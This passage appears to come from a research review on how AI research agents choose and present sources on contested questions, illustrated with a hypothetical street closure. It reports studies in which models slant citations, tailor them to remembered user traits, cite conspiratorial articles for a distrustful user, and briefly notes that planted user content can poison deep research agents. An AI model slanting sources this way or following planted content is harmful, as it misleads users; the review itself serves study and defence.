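Random ranking based on relevance didn't help women, because the relevance scores already favoured men. Forced ranking helped but tended to put women lower in the list. With logarithmic weights, two women in the last two places of five would receive 27.7% of the exposure, close to the 29.2% in the test. Representative random ranking solved this, but the share of correctly cited answers was about 30% lower than with standard or forced ranking. Tikoo attributes the drop to less relevant biographies moving up the list. The test used one model and four question templates, so the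 size of the drop could be quite different with other models or questions.

Among these studies of models as readers, only Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested political opinions, alongside gender. They wrote 200 neutral questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer. One asks about the effects of animal agriculture, with one answer stressing rural jobs and the other stressing environmental damage. The model had to pick an answer after reading two, three or five short statements. Zhao and colleagues varied which side's statement appeared in each position and fitted the formula

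$$R=\sum_p w_p\,E_p+b$$

where $R$ is the average lean of the answers, from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative), and $E_p$ is the average lean of the statements in position $p$. The weight $w_p$ is the influence of that position, and $b$ is mostly the model's own lean. On political questions, the formula explained between 90% and 99% of the variation in $R$ for combinations of statements that they had left out when fitting it.

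The weights differed between models, contrary to the assumption that a model reads everything equally. On political questions, Llama and Gemma relied most on the first statements, Mistral on those at both ends, and Qwen on all of them about equally. On gender questions, Qwen relied more on later documents. The usual weights for human readers could therefore be badly wrong for a model. If a model reversed the logarithmic weights, giving the last document the most weight, C's exposure in the order A, A, A, B, C would be 33.9% instead of 13.1%.

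Zhao and colleagues then used the fitted weights to choose documents. Their algorithm, FARO, adjusts the relevance score of each document $i$ in each position:

$$\text{Rel}_i-\frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is −1 for a liberal document and +1 for a conservative one, and $|Q|$ is the number of questions. FARO finds the best assignment of documents to positions for each of 81 values of $\mu$. It then keeps the most relevant result with a predicted lean between −0.1 and +0.1. The table shows the actual political lean when the model read five statements. A relevance of 1 means that FARO kept the five most relevant of the 20 candidates, and 0 means that it chose the five least relevant.

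| Model | Lean with no documents | Lean with the usual top five | Lean with FARO | Relevance with FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.25 | +0.04 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.23 | −0.37 | +0.08 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 |

FARO brought the scores of three of the four models close to zero. Gemma's scores barely changed, and they were low partly because refusals count as zero. It refused 89% of the questions when it had no documents and 33.5% when it had the usual top five.

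Aiming for a neutral answer can require a slanted set of sources. Qwen leans strongly left by itself, so bringing its answers to the centre requires more conservative documents than liberal ones. Readers who opened the sources of a research report would find that slant, and the agent would need a different set of documents for every model. Zhao and colleagues point out that an equal split is a target for their specially written questions, not a general rule. Like the stance score in the previous section, the average can hide one-sided answers. A report can include both arguments, which these models could not do.

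The models in the test were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently to retrieved text. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agreed with demographic stereotypes. In one setting, adding web pages raised the rate from 5.9% to 25.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but lowered it from 5.9% to 4.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

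More exposure doesn't guarantee a better answer about a group, either. In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had two models write Wikipedia articles from their titles, and titles from their articles, using ten retrieved documents as examples. They grouped the pages by popularity, topic age, article age and first letter of the title, so the study didn't test demographic groups or opinions. For each group, they measured exposure (its share of the retrieved documents), utility (how much its documents improved answers) and attribution (how much the answers relied on them).

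Retrieval raised accuracy overall but often widened the gaps between groups. When one model wrote articles about geography, the gap between the best- and worst-served popularity groups grew from 8.3 points without retrieval to 20.8 points with it. More exposure went with more accurate answers for some groupings and less accurate answers for others. Each of these correlations compared only four groups, so individual results could easily be due to chance. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that some groups had more room to improve, and so gained a lot from a few documents. If that also holds for viewpoints, one good document on disabled access could improve the report on the street more than another article on air quality, since the model can probably cover air quality well already.

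## What the model does with the sources it is given

The agent's report can leave out disabled access even if its list of sources about the street is well chosen, with two A documents and one each for B, C and D. The model still decides which results to open, which documents to cite, and how much space and credit to give each viewpoint. A report that reduces the courier's reasons to "some drivers have complained" mentions C but gives it very little credit.

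Finished reports often favour one side. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search products, put debate questions to several deep research agents and classed between 54.7% and 94.8% of their answers as one-sided, depending on the agent. Among ordinary AI search engines, Perplexity wrote the longest answers, with 18.8 statements on average, yet more than 83% of its answers to debate questions took one side. One-sided sources could explain some of this, so researchers have to hold the available sources fixed to measure how much the model itself contributes.

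### Which sources the model picks

The documents an agent opens can differ from the pool it chose them from. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 200 questions from medical reviews, with about 16 candidate studies per question. Each study had a score from −1 to +1 for the direction of its evidence, and two language models each opened four studies, one per round of searching. The average score of the opened studies differed from the average of all the candidates by 0.17, and it changed by 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first. Reading only four of 16 studies would produce some error by chance alone. A citation check wouldn't catch the error, because every sentence could match its source while the report as a whole misrepresents the pool.

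An outlet's name also affects which sources a model chooses. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 for latent source preferences, a tendency to favour some sources regardless of what they publish. The researchers took pairs of news stories that had the same content in different words, attached an outlet's name to each story, and asked the model which one had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose every outlet about half the time. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the outlets' selection rates had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets.

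Khan and colleagues then used real news. For each of 3,855 events, AllSides had collected an article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and each model had to pick one to publish. The models did this with the outlets' names hidden, shown, and swapped between articles. Most of the larger models chose right-leaning articles less often than left-leaning or centrist ones, and showing the names increased the skew. When a right-leaning article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, the models still tended to choose it.

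An article from a left-leaning outlet normally differs from other outlets' articles in both its text and its label, so a model that picks it could be responding to either. The swap changes only the label, so a change in the model's choice has to come from the label.

Favouring an outlet can be reasonable, since the prompt asked about journalistic standards and some outlets do have higher ones. Khan and colleagues take no position on which preferences are desirable. But an agent looking for a source on delivery hours needs the document that best argues the point. If it chose by reputation, it would probably pass over a courier's forum post, even if that post made the case best.

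Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Specific instructions worked better in another experiment, in which models chose between sellers on Amazon. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. Telling an agent to choose one document for each viewpoint will therefore probably work better than telling it to be unbiased. The agent could also hide outlets' names while it matches documents to viewpoints, then restore them when it judges the evidence. It would have to hide web addresses too, because many of the models ranked outlets similarly whether they were identified by name or by address.

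These results cover only part of what agents cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) counted 366,087 citations, of which 9.0% went to news outlets. Sources about the street would probably include council papers, charity briefings and forum posts, and models may choose among those quite differently.

### One remembered sentence about the user

Many AI products store facts from earlier conversations and supply them to the model later. Hagar tested whether such a memory changes which sources a model cites. The experiment used TRACE, a tool Hagar built on an open-source harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memories. An open-source harness lets a researcher change the memory while keeping everything else the same, which commercial products rarely allow.

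The five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections ranged from whether fraud was likely to decide the result to which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and one that made a false claim or promoted a conspiracy theory. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each answered every question ten times under each of ten memory conditions, for 3,000 trials in total. Hagar shuffled the articles between repetitions and compared each answer with the one the same model gave to the same question without memory, with the articles in the same order.

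To measure political lean, Hagar looked at the first three articles cited:

$$\text{lean}=\frac{\text{right-leaning articles}-\text{left-leaning articles}}{\text{articles counted (up to three)}}$$

Without a memory, all six models leaned left, from −0.10 for Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.36 means about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article among the first three. The search results had equal numbers of each, so the lean came from the models' choices. The experiment can't show whether the models were responding to the outlets' names or to the articles. The table gives the average effect of each memory.

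| What the agent remembered | What Hagar measured | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The user likes a named left-leaning outlet | Answers citing it among the first three | +33.0 points |
| The user likes a named centrist outlet | Answers citing it among the first three | +32.7 points |
| The user likes a named right-leaning outlet | Answers citing it among the first three | +39.0 points |
| The user is a Republican | Lean | +0.125 |
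| The user is a Democrat | Lean | −0.035 (possibly chance) |
| The user distrusts mainstream media | Lean | +0.123 |
| The user distrusts mainstream media | Answers citing the false or conspiratorial article | +6.3 points |

A shift of 0.125 amounts to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. Because the models' sources leaned left to begin with, this moved the average for Republican users closer to an even split without passing it. Two people who asked the same question could therefore get different sources, and a Republican's would be more balanced on average. Neither a memory about a houseplant nor the user's job had a detectable effect, although Hagar chose two occupations with strong political associations, college professor and real estate broker.

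The rise in citations of false or conspiratorial articles came from Opus 5.5, which cited them in 24% of answers without a memory and 54% with the distrust memory. The changes for Fable 5.1 (6% to 20%) and Sonnet 5.5 (26% to 20%) could be chance, and the OpenAI models never cited these articles. A model may cite a false article to correct it, but the reader still gets the link. The rise was also less robust than the other results when Hagar varied the analysis. Besides expressing distrust, the memory described the user as developing a theory about the integrity of the election, which is almost a request for material on that theory.

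### Adapting to the user without dropping viewpoints

People who like a particular newspaper may be glad to see it cited, and Khan and colleagues suggest that users should be able to adjust or override a model's source preferences. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish this kind of personalisation, which aims to suit one person, from pluralism, which requires an answer to represent many people. A system can achieve either without the other.

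The two aims conflict most when an answer cites few sources. The Claude models already cited most of the ten articles, so the preferred outlet mainly moved up the list. The GPT models cited about three, so the preference brought in an outlet they would otherwise have skipped, often in place of another. The share of GPT-6 Luna's answers that cited the preferred right-leaning outlet among the first three sources rose from 8% to 58%. If a report on the street cited only three sources, a preference for the traders' newsletter could easily push out the only source for C or D.

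Some adaptation to the reader may help people encounter other views. Cau and Tintarev suspect that opposing articles at the top put people off. If so, opening a report with a source the reader trusts might persuade them to read the rest.

A sensible rule is to let information about the user change how the report presents viewpoints, but not which viewpoints it includes. If a wheelchair user asks about the street, the report could begin with parking near the pharmacy and cover it in more detail. It should still explain the traders' case and give the poll's figure of 52% for a full closure. The agent can help enforce this by choosing sources without access to its memories and giving those memories only to the model that writes the report. If the user asks for a restriction, such as local papers only, the agent should follow it and state it in the report.

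### Measuring coverage in the written answer

A list of citations can't show whether the text does justice to each viewpoint. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, put that question to people who hold the views. Their benchmark tests for Overton pluralism, the inclusion of every reasonable viewpoint in one answer. A representative sample of 1,208 US participants took part, and the study covered 60 questions and eight models. Participants rated how well the models' answers represented their own viewpoint. The method then sorts the ratings into opinion groups and calculates the share of groups that an answer $y$ represents well enough:

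$$\text{OvertonScore}(y)=\frac{|\{g\in G:\ \bar r_g(y)>\tau\}|}{|G|}$$

where $G$ is the set of groups, $\bar r_g(y)$ is group $g$'s average rating on a scale from 1 to 5, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at 4. Suppose the street's four groups gave a report average ratings of 4.6 (A), 4.2 (B), 3.7 (C) and 2.4 (D). The report would score 0.5, even if it mentioned all four viewpoints, because the people who hold C and D didn't think it represented them. This makes the score sensitive to credit as well as to inclusion.

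The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest, so a typical answer satisfied well under half of the groups. Because surveys on this scale are slow and expensive, the benchmark also has an automated version in which a model predicts the ratings. The rankings from this version had a correlation of 0.88 with those from human ratings. Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer the automated version as a practical proxy, not a replacement for asking people.

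*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that the Overton score always improves when an answer adds another perspective, even though adding one group's view may make another group like the answer less, and a longer answer is harder to read. The paper instead measures how far people on opposing sides approve of the same answer. Approval reflects both drawbacks, but dividing people into two sides would put A, C and D together again.

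Pairing coverage with validity penalizes an answer for including viewpoints that nobody holds. Suppose one report lists 12 viewpoints about the street, including the four real ones, and another lists only A, B and C. The long report has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.33, while the short one has a coverage of 0.75 and a validity of 1. Combining the two measures as with precision and recall gives an F1 score of 0.5 for the long report and 0.86 for the short one. Wu and Bodhwani add that an evaluator should check separately for rare viewpoints, because a good average can hide their absence.

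A research agent should count a viewpoint as valid if it appears in the survey or if the agent has a document in which someone who holds the viewpoint argues for it. Otherwise, if the survey reached no couriers, a viewpoint about delivery hours would look invented even if couriers held it.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* found a similar trade-off between coverage and validity in creative tasks. Five models suggested uses for everyday objects. At a low randomness setting, they covered 20.8% of the human suggestions on average, and 97.1% of the models' suggestions resembled a human one. At a higher setting, coverage rose to 49.5%, but the share resembling a human suggestion fell to 91.7%. A second sample of people covered 88.9% of the human suggestions. The models mostly missed unusual suggestions. If political opinions follow the same pattern, asking a model for more varied answers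 will recover some missing viewpoints but leave out many of the rarest.

### Training a model to cover more viewpoints

Developers can also reward coverage directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a system that does so with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model writes a list of perspectives followed by a summary. A smaller model compares each perspective with a reference list and pairs the two only if each is the other's closest match, so five rewordings of one view can't earn credit five times. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

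$$R=1.5\,r_{\text{cov}}+0.3\,r_{\text{uniq}}$$

where $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches and $r_{\text{uniq}}$ is the share of its own perspectives that are distinct. The system applies both parts in steps.

On the researchers' own test, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 21.0 out of 100 for expressing the reference perspectives before training and 47.2 after. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with explicit instructions to present several perspectives. The trained model's advantage was smaller on unfamiliar questions. On an adapted version of the Overton benchmark, it scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the untrained model with explicit instructions and 0.441 for GPT-5.4. A small model can therefore learn to present several views, but on this benchmark it didn't outscore a much stronger model that was only instructed to do so.

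Without the reward for distinct perspectives, a smaller version of the model learned to write longer and longer answers. Its coverage was about the same, but more of its perspectives repeated one another. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage was worse and cut the score on the easiest questions from 54.6 to 43.7.

Neither part of the reward penalises invented viewpoints. If an answer about the street matched all four references and added four distinct views that nobody holds, both $r_{\text{cov}}$ and $r_{\text{uniq}}$ would be 1, although its validity would be 0.5. The reference perspectives are also machine-written and may favour majority values, although people reviewed them. A developer training a research agent could reduce both problems by rewarding a viewpoint only when the agent cites a document that argues for it.

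### When several model agents deliberate

Some systems give different sources or roles to several model agents and let them discuss the question before answering. This may not preserve disagreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents' positions converged and that much of the relevant information disappeared during the discussion.

The experiment used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 public issues from news articles, each in the form of a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 divided the background to each question into short factual statements and marked those whose omission could change someone's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, then took part in three rounds of discussion. In most of the tests, all the agents in a group used the same model: GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. Wan and colleagues tracked which facts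 the agents still mentioned and how divided they remained, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{\theta\in\{\text{yes},\,\text{no}\}} p(\theta)\log p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the share of agents with position $\theta$. Entropy is highest when the agents are evenly split and zero when they all agree.

Entropy fell steadily from round to round. By the end, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's statement, depending on the model, the type of question and which agents could talk to each other. Summarising accounts for only part of the loss. On the news questions, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the critical facts over three rounds when the agents had no contact, and 67.8% when every agent could read all the others. The facts that survived tended to be more general than those that were lost. In the street example, "residents want cleaner air" would probably survive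 longer than "the pharmacy has the only ramp".

The discussions also drifted towards the model's own opinion. The final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts.

Mixing models is not a clear solution either. On the news questions, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT versions. But groups of only Gemini 3 kept 62% to 65%, and groups of only Qwen 3.5 kept 70% to 72%. The mixed group may have done better than the GPT group mainly because two of its members lose fewer facts. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that any discussion needs some compression, and that researchers still have to work out which omissions are harmful.

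### Drafting each viewpoint from its own sources

A research agent can avoid much of this by writing about each viewpoint separately before combining them. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), an early example, several small models, each trained on text from a different community, comment on the question, and a larger model combines their comments into one answer. This improved coverage of different values by up to 50.3% in the paper's tests. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the larger model can't restore a perspective that none of the small models supplied.

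For a research agent, documents can replace the specially trained models. The agent gives a model only the documents for D and asks for a short passage with D's main reason, any conditions attached to it, and citations. It does the same for A, B and C in separate sessions, so the twelve articles about clean air can't crowd out the one about parking. The writer then receives four passages instead of all the sources. It may have to return to the documents to explain how one viewpoint bears on another, such as whether delivery hours would meet the traders' objection.

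The agent can also fix the space for each viewpoint in advance. If the report has 400 words for the four viewpoints, the agent could guarantee each one 60 words and divide the remaining 160 in proportion to their poll shares. This gives A 143 words, B 105, C 79 and D 73. Dividing all 400 words by poll share would leave D with 32, barely enough to state the position and too few to explain it.

The conditions are the easiest part to lose when the writer merges the passages. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of the evidence, tracking caveats explicitly and checking both before the agents reach a conclusion, though they haven't tested these ideas. For the street, the record would need only one line per viewpoint, giving its reason, condition and source. The agent could then compare the finished report with each line. "Most residents want the street closed" would fail the comparison,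 but "About half want a full closure, and another fifth want it closed with delivery hours or disabled access" would pass.

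## Weak evidence, false balance and manufactured opinion

Suppose the poll about the street had also found a few people who want it kept open because they think exhaust fumes are harmless. A coverage rule would give each of the five viewpoints, including this one, E, one of the agent's five places, so a fifth of the sources would deny something that medical research settled long ago. The selection would accurately record what people think, but readers might conclude that scientists are divided. This is probably the most serious objection to giving every viewpoint a place.

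### What false balance does to readers

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to journalists' habit of presenting both sides so that readers can make up their own minds. This habit causes trouble when journalists apply it to facts as well as opinions.

Exact figures about expert opinion don't fully protect readers from false balance. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed 393 people how a panel of economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars. They were split on the other two, which included whether a higher minimum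 wage would cost jobs. Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read two comments, and knew that Koehler had picked one from an economist on each side.

People who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists, mainly on the two statements where agreement was strong. On those statements, they were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. In similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was modest, but it was larger when participants had to rate each comment. A report that explains each side's case also draws attention to individual arguments, so a single line about the consensus may not be enough.

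Stating what most experts think still helps. Northwestern University (2022) describes experiments by Imundo and Rapp in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the expert consensus. For viewpoint E, the agent should therefore say clearly that exhaust fumes harm health and give the opposite claim much less space, such as a single sentence.

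Climate reporting is the best-known case of false balance. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) blamed the norm of balanced reporting for US newspaper coverage that was out of step with climate science, and people still cite their study as evidence of a current problem. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) updated the evidence in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, using 17 newspapers in five countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific consensus, 6% balanced it against contrarian views, and 4% denied or played down the human influence. Accuracy seemed to improve over the period. False balance had become uncommon in these newspapers, but critics had watched climate coverage for years, and nobody watches reports about one shopping street that closely.

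In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, with users who ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical. None of the models resorted to false balance when users doubted the science. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker under the same pressure, so developers can't assume a model that resists sceptical users on one subject will do so on another.

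The developer's instructions could also cause false balance. Yang and colleagues told the model to weigh both sides, in a prompt that also described every question as contested and forbade the model to say that the documents were insufficient. This was reasonable for the policy disputes they studied. But a developer who used the same prompt for a question about whether exhaust fumes are harmful would in effect be telling the model to produce false balance.

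### Due weight and due impartiality

Wikipedia handles this problem with a rule called due weight, which requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of how common they are among the public. An article on air pollution can therefore leave out E or mention it briefly.

The rule works well for facts, because people who have studied a subject are more likely to be right about it, but it works less well for value judgements. If the reliable sources on the street are council papers and the local press, and both mostly discuss trade and air quality, due weight would leave little room for disabled access. The people who need to park near the pharmacy have a legitimate view on access even if they have never published anything.

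Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, requires British broadcasters, including the BBC, to follow a rule of "due impartiality". "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, and under Ofcom's code the rule doesn't require equal time for every view. On major controversies, a broadcaster must include a suitably wide range of significant views and give them due weight, either in each programme or in clearly linked ones. On lesser matters, it can spread the balance over a longer series. The stricter rule for major controversies suits a one-off report on the street better.

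*Regulator finds BBC in breach of due impartiality rule* (Prosser, 2018) describes how the BBC broke the broadcasting code in an interview with Lord Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent climate sceptic. Lawson said the UN's climate panel had confirmed that there had been no increase in extreme weather for ten years. *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards* (BBC News) reports that this was false and that the presenter didn't challenge it. Ofcom, the regulator, accepted that the programme had good reason to cover climate change, but objected that nobody clearly told listeners that Lawson's view ran counter to the weight of scientific opinion.

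A research agent could follow the same principle by describing the state of the evidence in the same sentence as the disputed claim, so readers don't miss it. It should also check the claim before deciding how much space to give it. According to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, the BBC's 2025 guidelines put impartiality ahead of accuracy, but the opposite order makes more sense for factual claims.

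### Who decides that a question is settled

All of this depends on someone judging correctly that the evidence is settled. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, thinks the site has become too ready to take sides. He points out that his 2002 draft of its neutrality policy told editors not to imply that any side of a dispute was correct. Part of the worry is that the people who decide which sources are reliable also largely decide which views count as significant. If they exclude a view too early, its supporters will find it harder to publish evidence that might change people's minds.

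Refusing to call anything settled also causes a problem, because it would give E the same standing as decades of research on air pollution. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to treat a factual claim as settled only when several independent reviews of the evidence agree. It should name and date those reviews so that readers can check whether newer work has superseded them.

A subtler mistake is to treat agreement about facts as agreement about policy. According to ScienceBlog, Boykoff and Boykoff also considered newspaper coverage of what to do about global warming biased, because 78% of articles gave "balanced" treatment to options ranging from voluntary to mandatory action. Climate scientists can estimate how each option would affect temperatures, but their agreement on the causes of warming doesn't settle whether governments should force people to act. The blog Inkstain objected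 that the study mischaracterised how science and policy interact. That criticism seems fair for the 78% figure, but it doesn't undermine the findings about the causes of climate change.

Small minorities of experts can also disagree with the majority about values. One of Koehler's statements was that consumers benefit when taxis can raise prices at busy times. Only 4% of the economists disagreed. One of them wrote that the policy was probably good, but that efficiency isn't the same as welfare and some people would lose. An agent that left out this economist's view as fringe would also leave out the concern about who loses under the policy.

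### Separating facts from values

The usual solution is to split a contested question into factual claims, which the agent weighs by evidence, and value claims, for which it samples viewpoints. Agrawal and colleagues give a mathematical version of the distinction. Let $\theta$ be what the agent wants to learn and $\mathcal{D}$ the documents it has. For a factual question with the true answer $\theta^*$, more documents should lead to

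$$P(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\to\delta(\theta-\theta^*)$$

which means that all the probability ends up on one answer. For a question of opinion, they should lead to

$$P(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\to P_{\text{pop}}(\theta)$$

where $P_{\text{pop}}$ is the distribution of opinion in the population.

The table applies this to some claims about the street.

| Claim | Kind | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
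| Shops lose trade when a street closes to cars | Factual, open | Weigh the studies and give an estimate with its uncertainty |
| Exhaust fumes are harmless | Factual, settled | State the evidence against it, briefly |
| Cleaner air is worth a 3% loss of trade | Value | Give the reasons of people who agree and people who don't |
| Losing some trade is better than making the pharmacy hard to reach | Value | The same |
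| Disabled people would still have adequate access | Both | Report the measurements and whose standard they use |

Suppose the agent finds two studies of trade after similar closures. A large one, with a comparison street, found that takings rose by 1%, with a standard error of 1 point. A survey of ten shops found a fall of 9%, with a standard error of 5 points. (These numbers are made up.) A rule that gave each side equal room would cite one of each, and a reader who split the difference would expect a fall of 4%. A standard way to combine the studies is to weight each result $x_i$ by its precision:

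$$\bar x=\frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard error. The large study gets a weight of 1 and the survey 0.04, so the combined estimate is a rise of 0.6%, with a 95% range from a fall of 1.3% to a rise of 2.5%. The formula accounts only for chance, so the agent should also ask whether the ten shopkeepers volunteered because they were already worried. It should ask too whether the other street was anything like this one.

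Even if trade usually holds up, the agent should still include viewpoint B. It should report that 28% of the people polled oppose the closure because they expect trade to suffer, then say what the studies found. It should also look for a version of B that is consistent with the evidence. A shopkeeper with thin margins might accept that trade usually holds up and still think cleaner air isn't worth even a small risk of having to close a family business. The agent should include that value judgement too.

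Models have been unreliable at the factual half of this work. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point truth scale of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. Web search helped only moderately, although PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving the models summaries of those articles raised their F1 scores by 233% on average, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to find the right summary and copy its verdict. Newer models may well do better without the summaries. But a local question is unlikely to have a published fact-check, so the agent has to judge the studies itself.

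A research agent also can't judge a factual claim by how many documents support it. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes a chatbot that drew on a collection of fringe science and gave misleading answers that looked knowledgeable.

Facts and opinions rarely appear in separate documents. Agrawal and colleagues note that even a search for parcel shipping rates can return sellers' complaints about them alongside the official price list. A letter from a trader might contain last year's takings, a forecast and a view about what the council owes local businesses, so the agent has to classify each claim separately.

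Some claims don't divide even then. Suppose the council says that disabled people would still have adequate access because the parking bays would move to a side street 150 metres from the pharmacy. The agent can check the distance, and it might find a survey in which 70 of 100 Blue Badge holders said they could walk that far. But that might mean once on a dry day, or every week in winter without pain, and only 40 might say they could do the second. Someone has to choose between these standards before asking whether the percentage is adequate, and that choice already involves a view about what disabled people are entitled to expect.

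There is probably no neutral test for the agent to find here. It can give the distance, say who chose the test behind the 70%, and include a disabled resident's account of what adequate access would mean. It should also attribute the word "adequate" to the council.

### Who publishes and who doesn't

Agrawal and colleagues' formula for opinion assumes that the documents are a fair sample of the population. If each person who holds viewpoint $v$ publishes $r_v$ documents on average, the viewpoint's share of the documents is

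$$d_v=\frac{p_v\,r_v}{\sum_u p_u\,r_u}$$

where $p_v$ is its share of the people. In the street's pool, A has nearly twice as many documents per supporter as D. If the people who hold B published ten times as much per person as everyone else, B would have 28% of the people and 80% of the documents. Searching for longer wouldn't help, because a larger pool only measures the wrong share more precisely. If nobody who holds a viewpoint has published anything, $r_v$ is zero and so is the viewpoint's share, however many documents the agent reads.

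Organised groups usually have the highest rates, and editors can add to the imbalance. McAllister and colleagues cite a study by Wetts (2020) in which three US newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those calling for it.

### Pages written by machines

Some of what looks like published human opinion may be written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked how often AI search products cite AI-generated pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different cited pages. They could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram, an AI-text detector, classed 3,056 of those (about 16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

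| Product | Share of cited pages classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 new texts by AI models, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%.

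Blocking a few bad websites wouldn't solve this, because 97% of the AI-generated pages were outside the 25 most cited sites. Most sites with any such pages had only one. This matters for an agent looking for less common viewpoints, since it will often search obscure sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a notice about AI use and found none.

An AI-generated page may still be true, and it may express a real person's opinion. A disabled resident who finds writing difficult could ask a chatbot to draft a letter to the council, and a detector would flag it. The audit shows that an agent can't take a page's existence as evidence that a person wrote it, but it didn't examine whether the pages contained opinions or whether anyone held them.

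People also plant material deliberately. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) shows that planted posts and comments can mislead deep research agents.

### Why a coverage rule rewards invention

An agent that tries to include every viewpoint gives people a reason to invent one. Suppose the owner of a nearby car park wants the street to stay open and can add one page to the pool of 20 documents. If the page repeats B, it will be one of six competing for B's single place. If it comes from a fictitious group of night-shift nurses who say they need to drive to work, it adds a new viewpoint that a covering set must include. With five places, that page would take A's second place. A selection proportional to the pool would leave the page out, because one document in 21 is too small a share.

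The rule that protects viewpoint D also protects the fake nurses, because each has only one document. The agent needs a way to tell them apart that doesn't depend on the number of documents.

To check whether an opinion is manufactured, a research agent can start by identifying the speaker. A group that existed before the dispute, names its officers and discloses its funders is harder to fake than one whose website appeared last month. But strictly requiring names would exclude many of the people coverage is meant to help, such as a courier who has good reason to stay anonymous when complaining about an employer's delivery schedule.

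The agent should also count independent origins instead of pages. MMR can push down copies of one press release, but it may well miss five differently worded blog posts that all quote the same unnamed nurse. The agent can find the origin by following links and quotations back to the earliest version. Repetition also affects readers. ANU's *‘Fuel to the fire’* reports an experiment in which repeated claims seemed truer to people, including claims by climate sceptics, although more than 90% of the participants endorsed climate science. A report that cites one press release five times could likewise make its claims seem truer.

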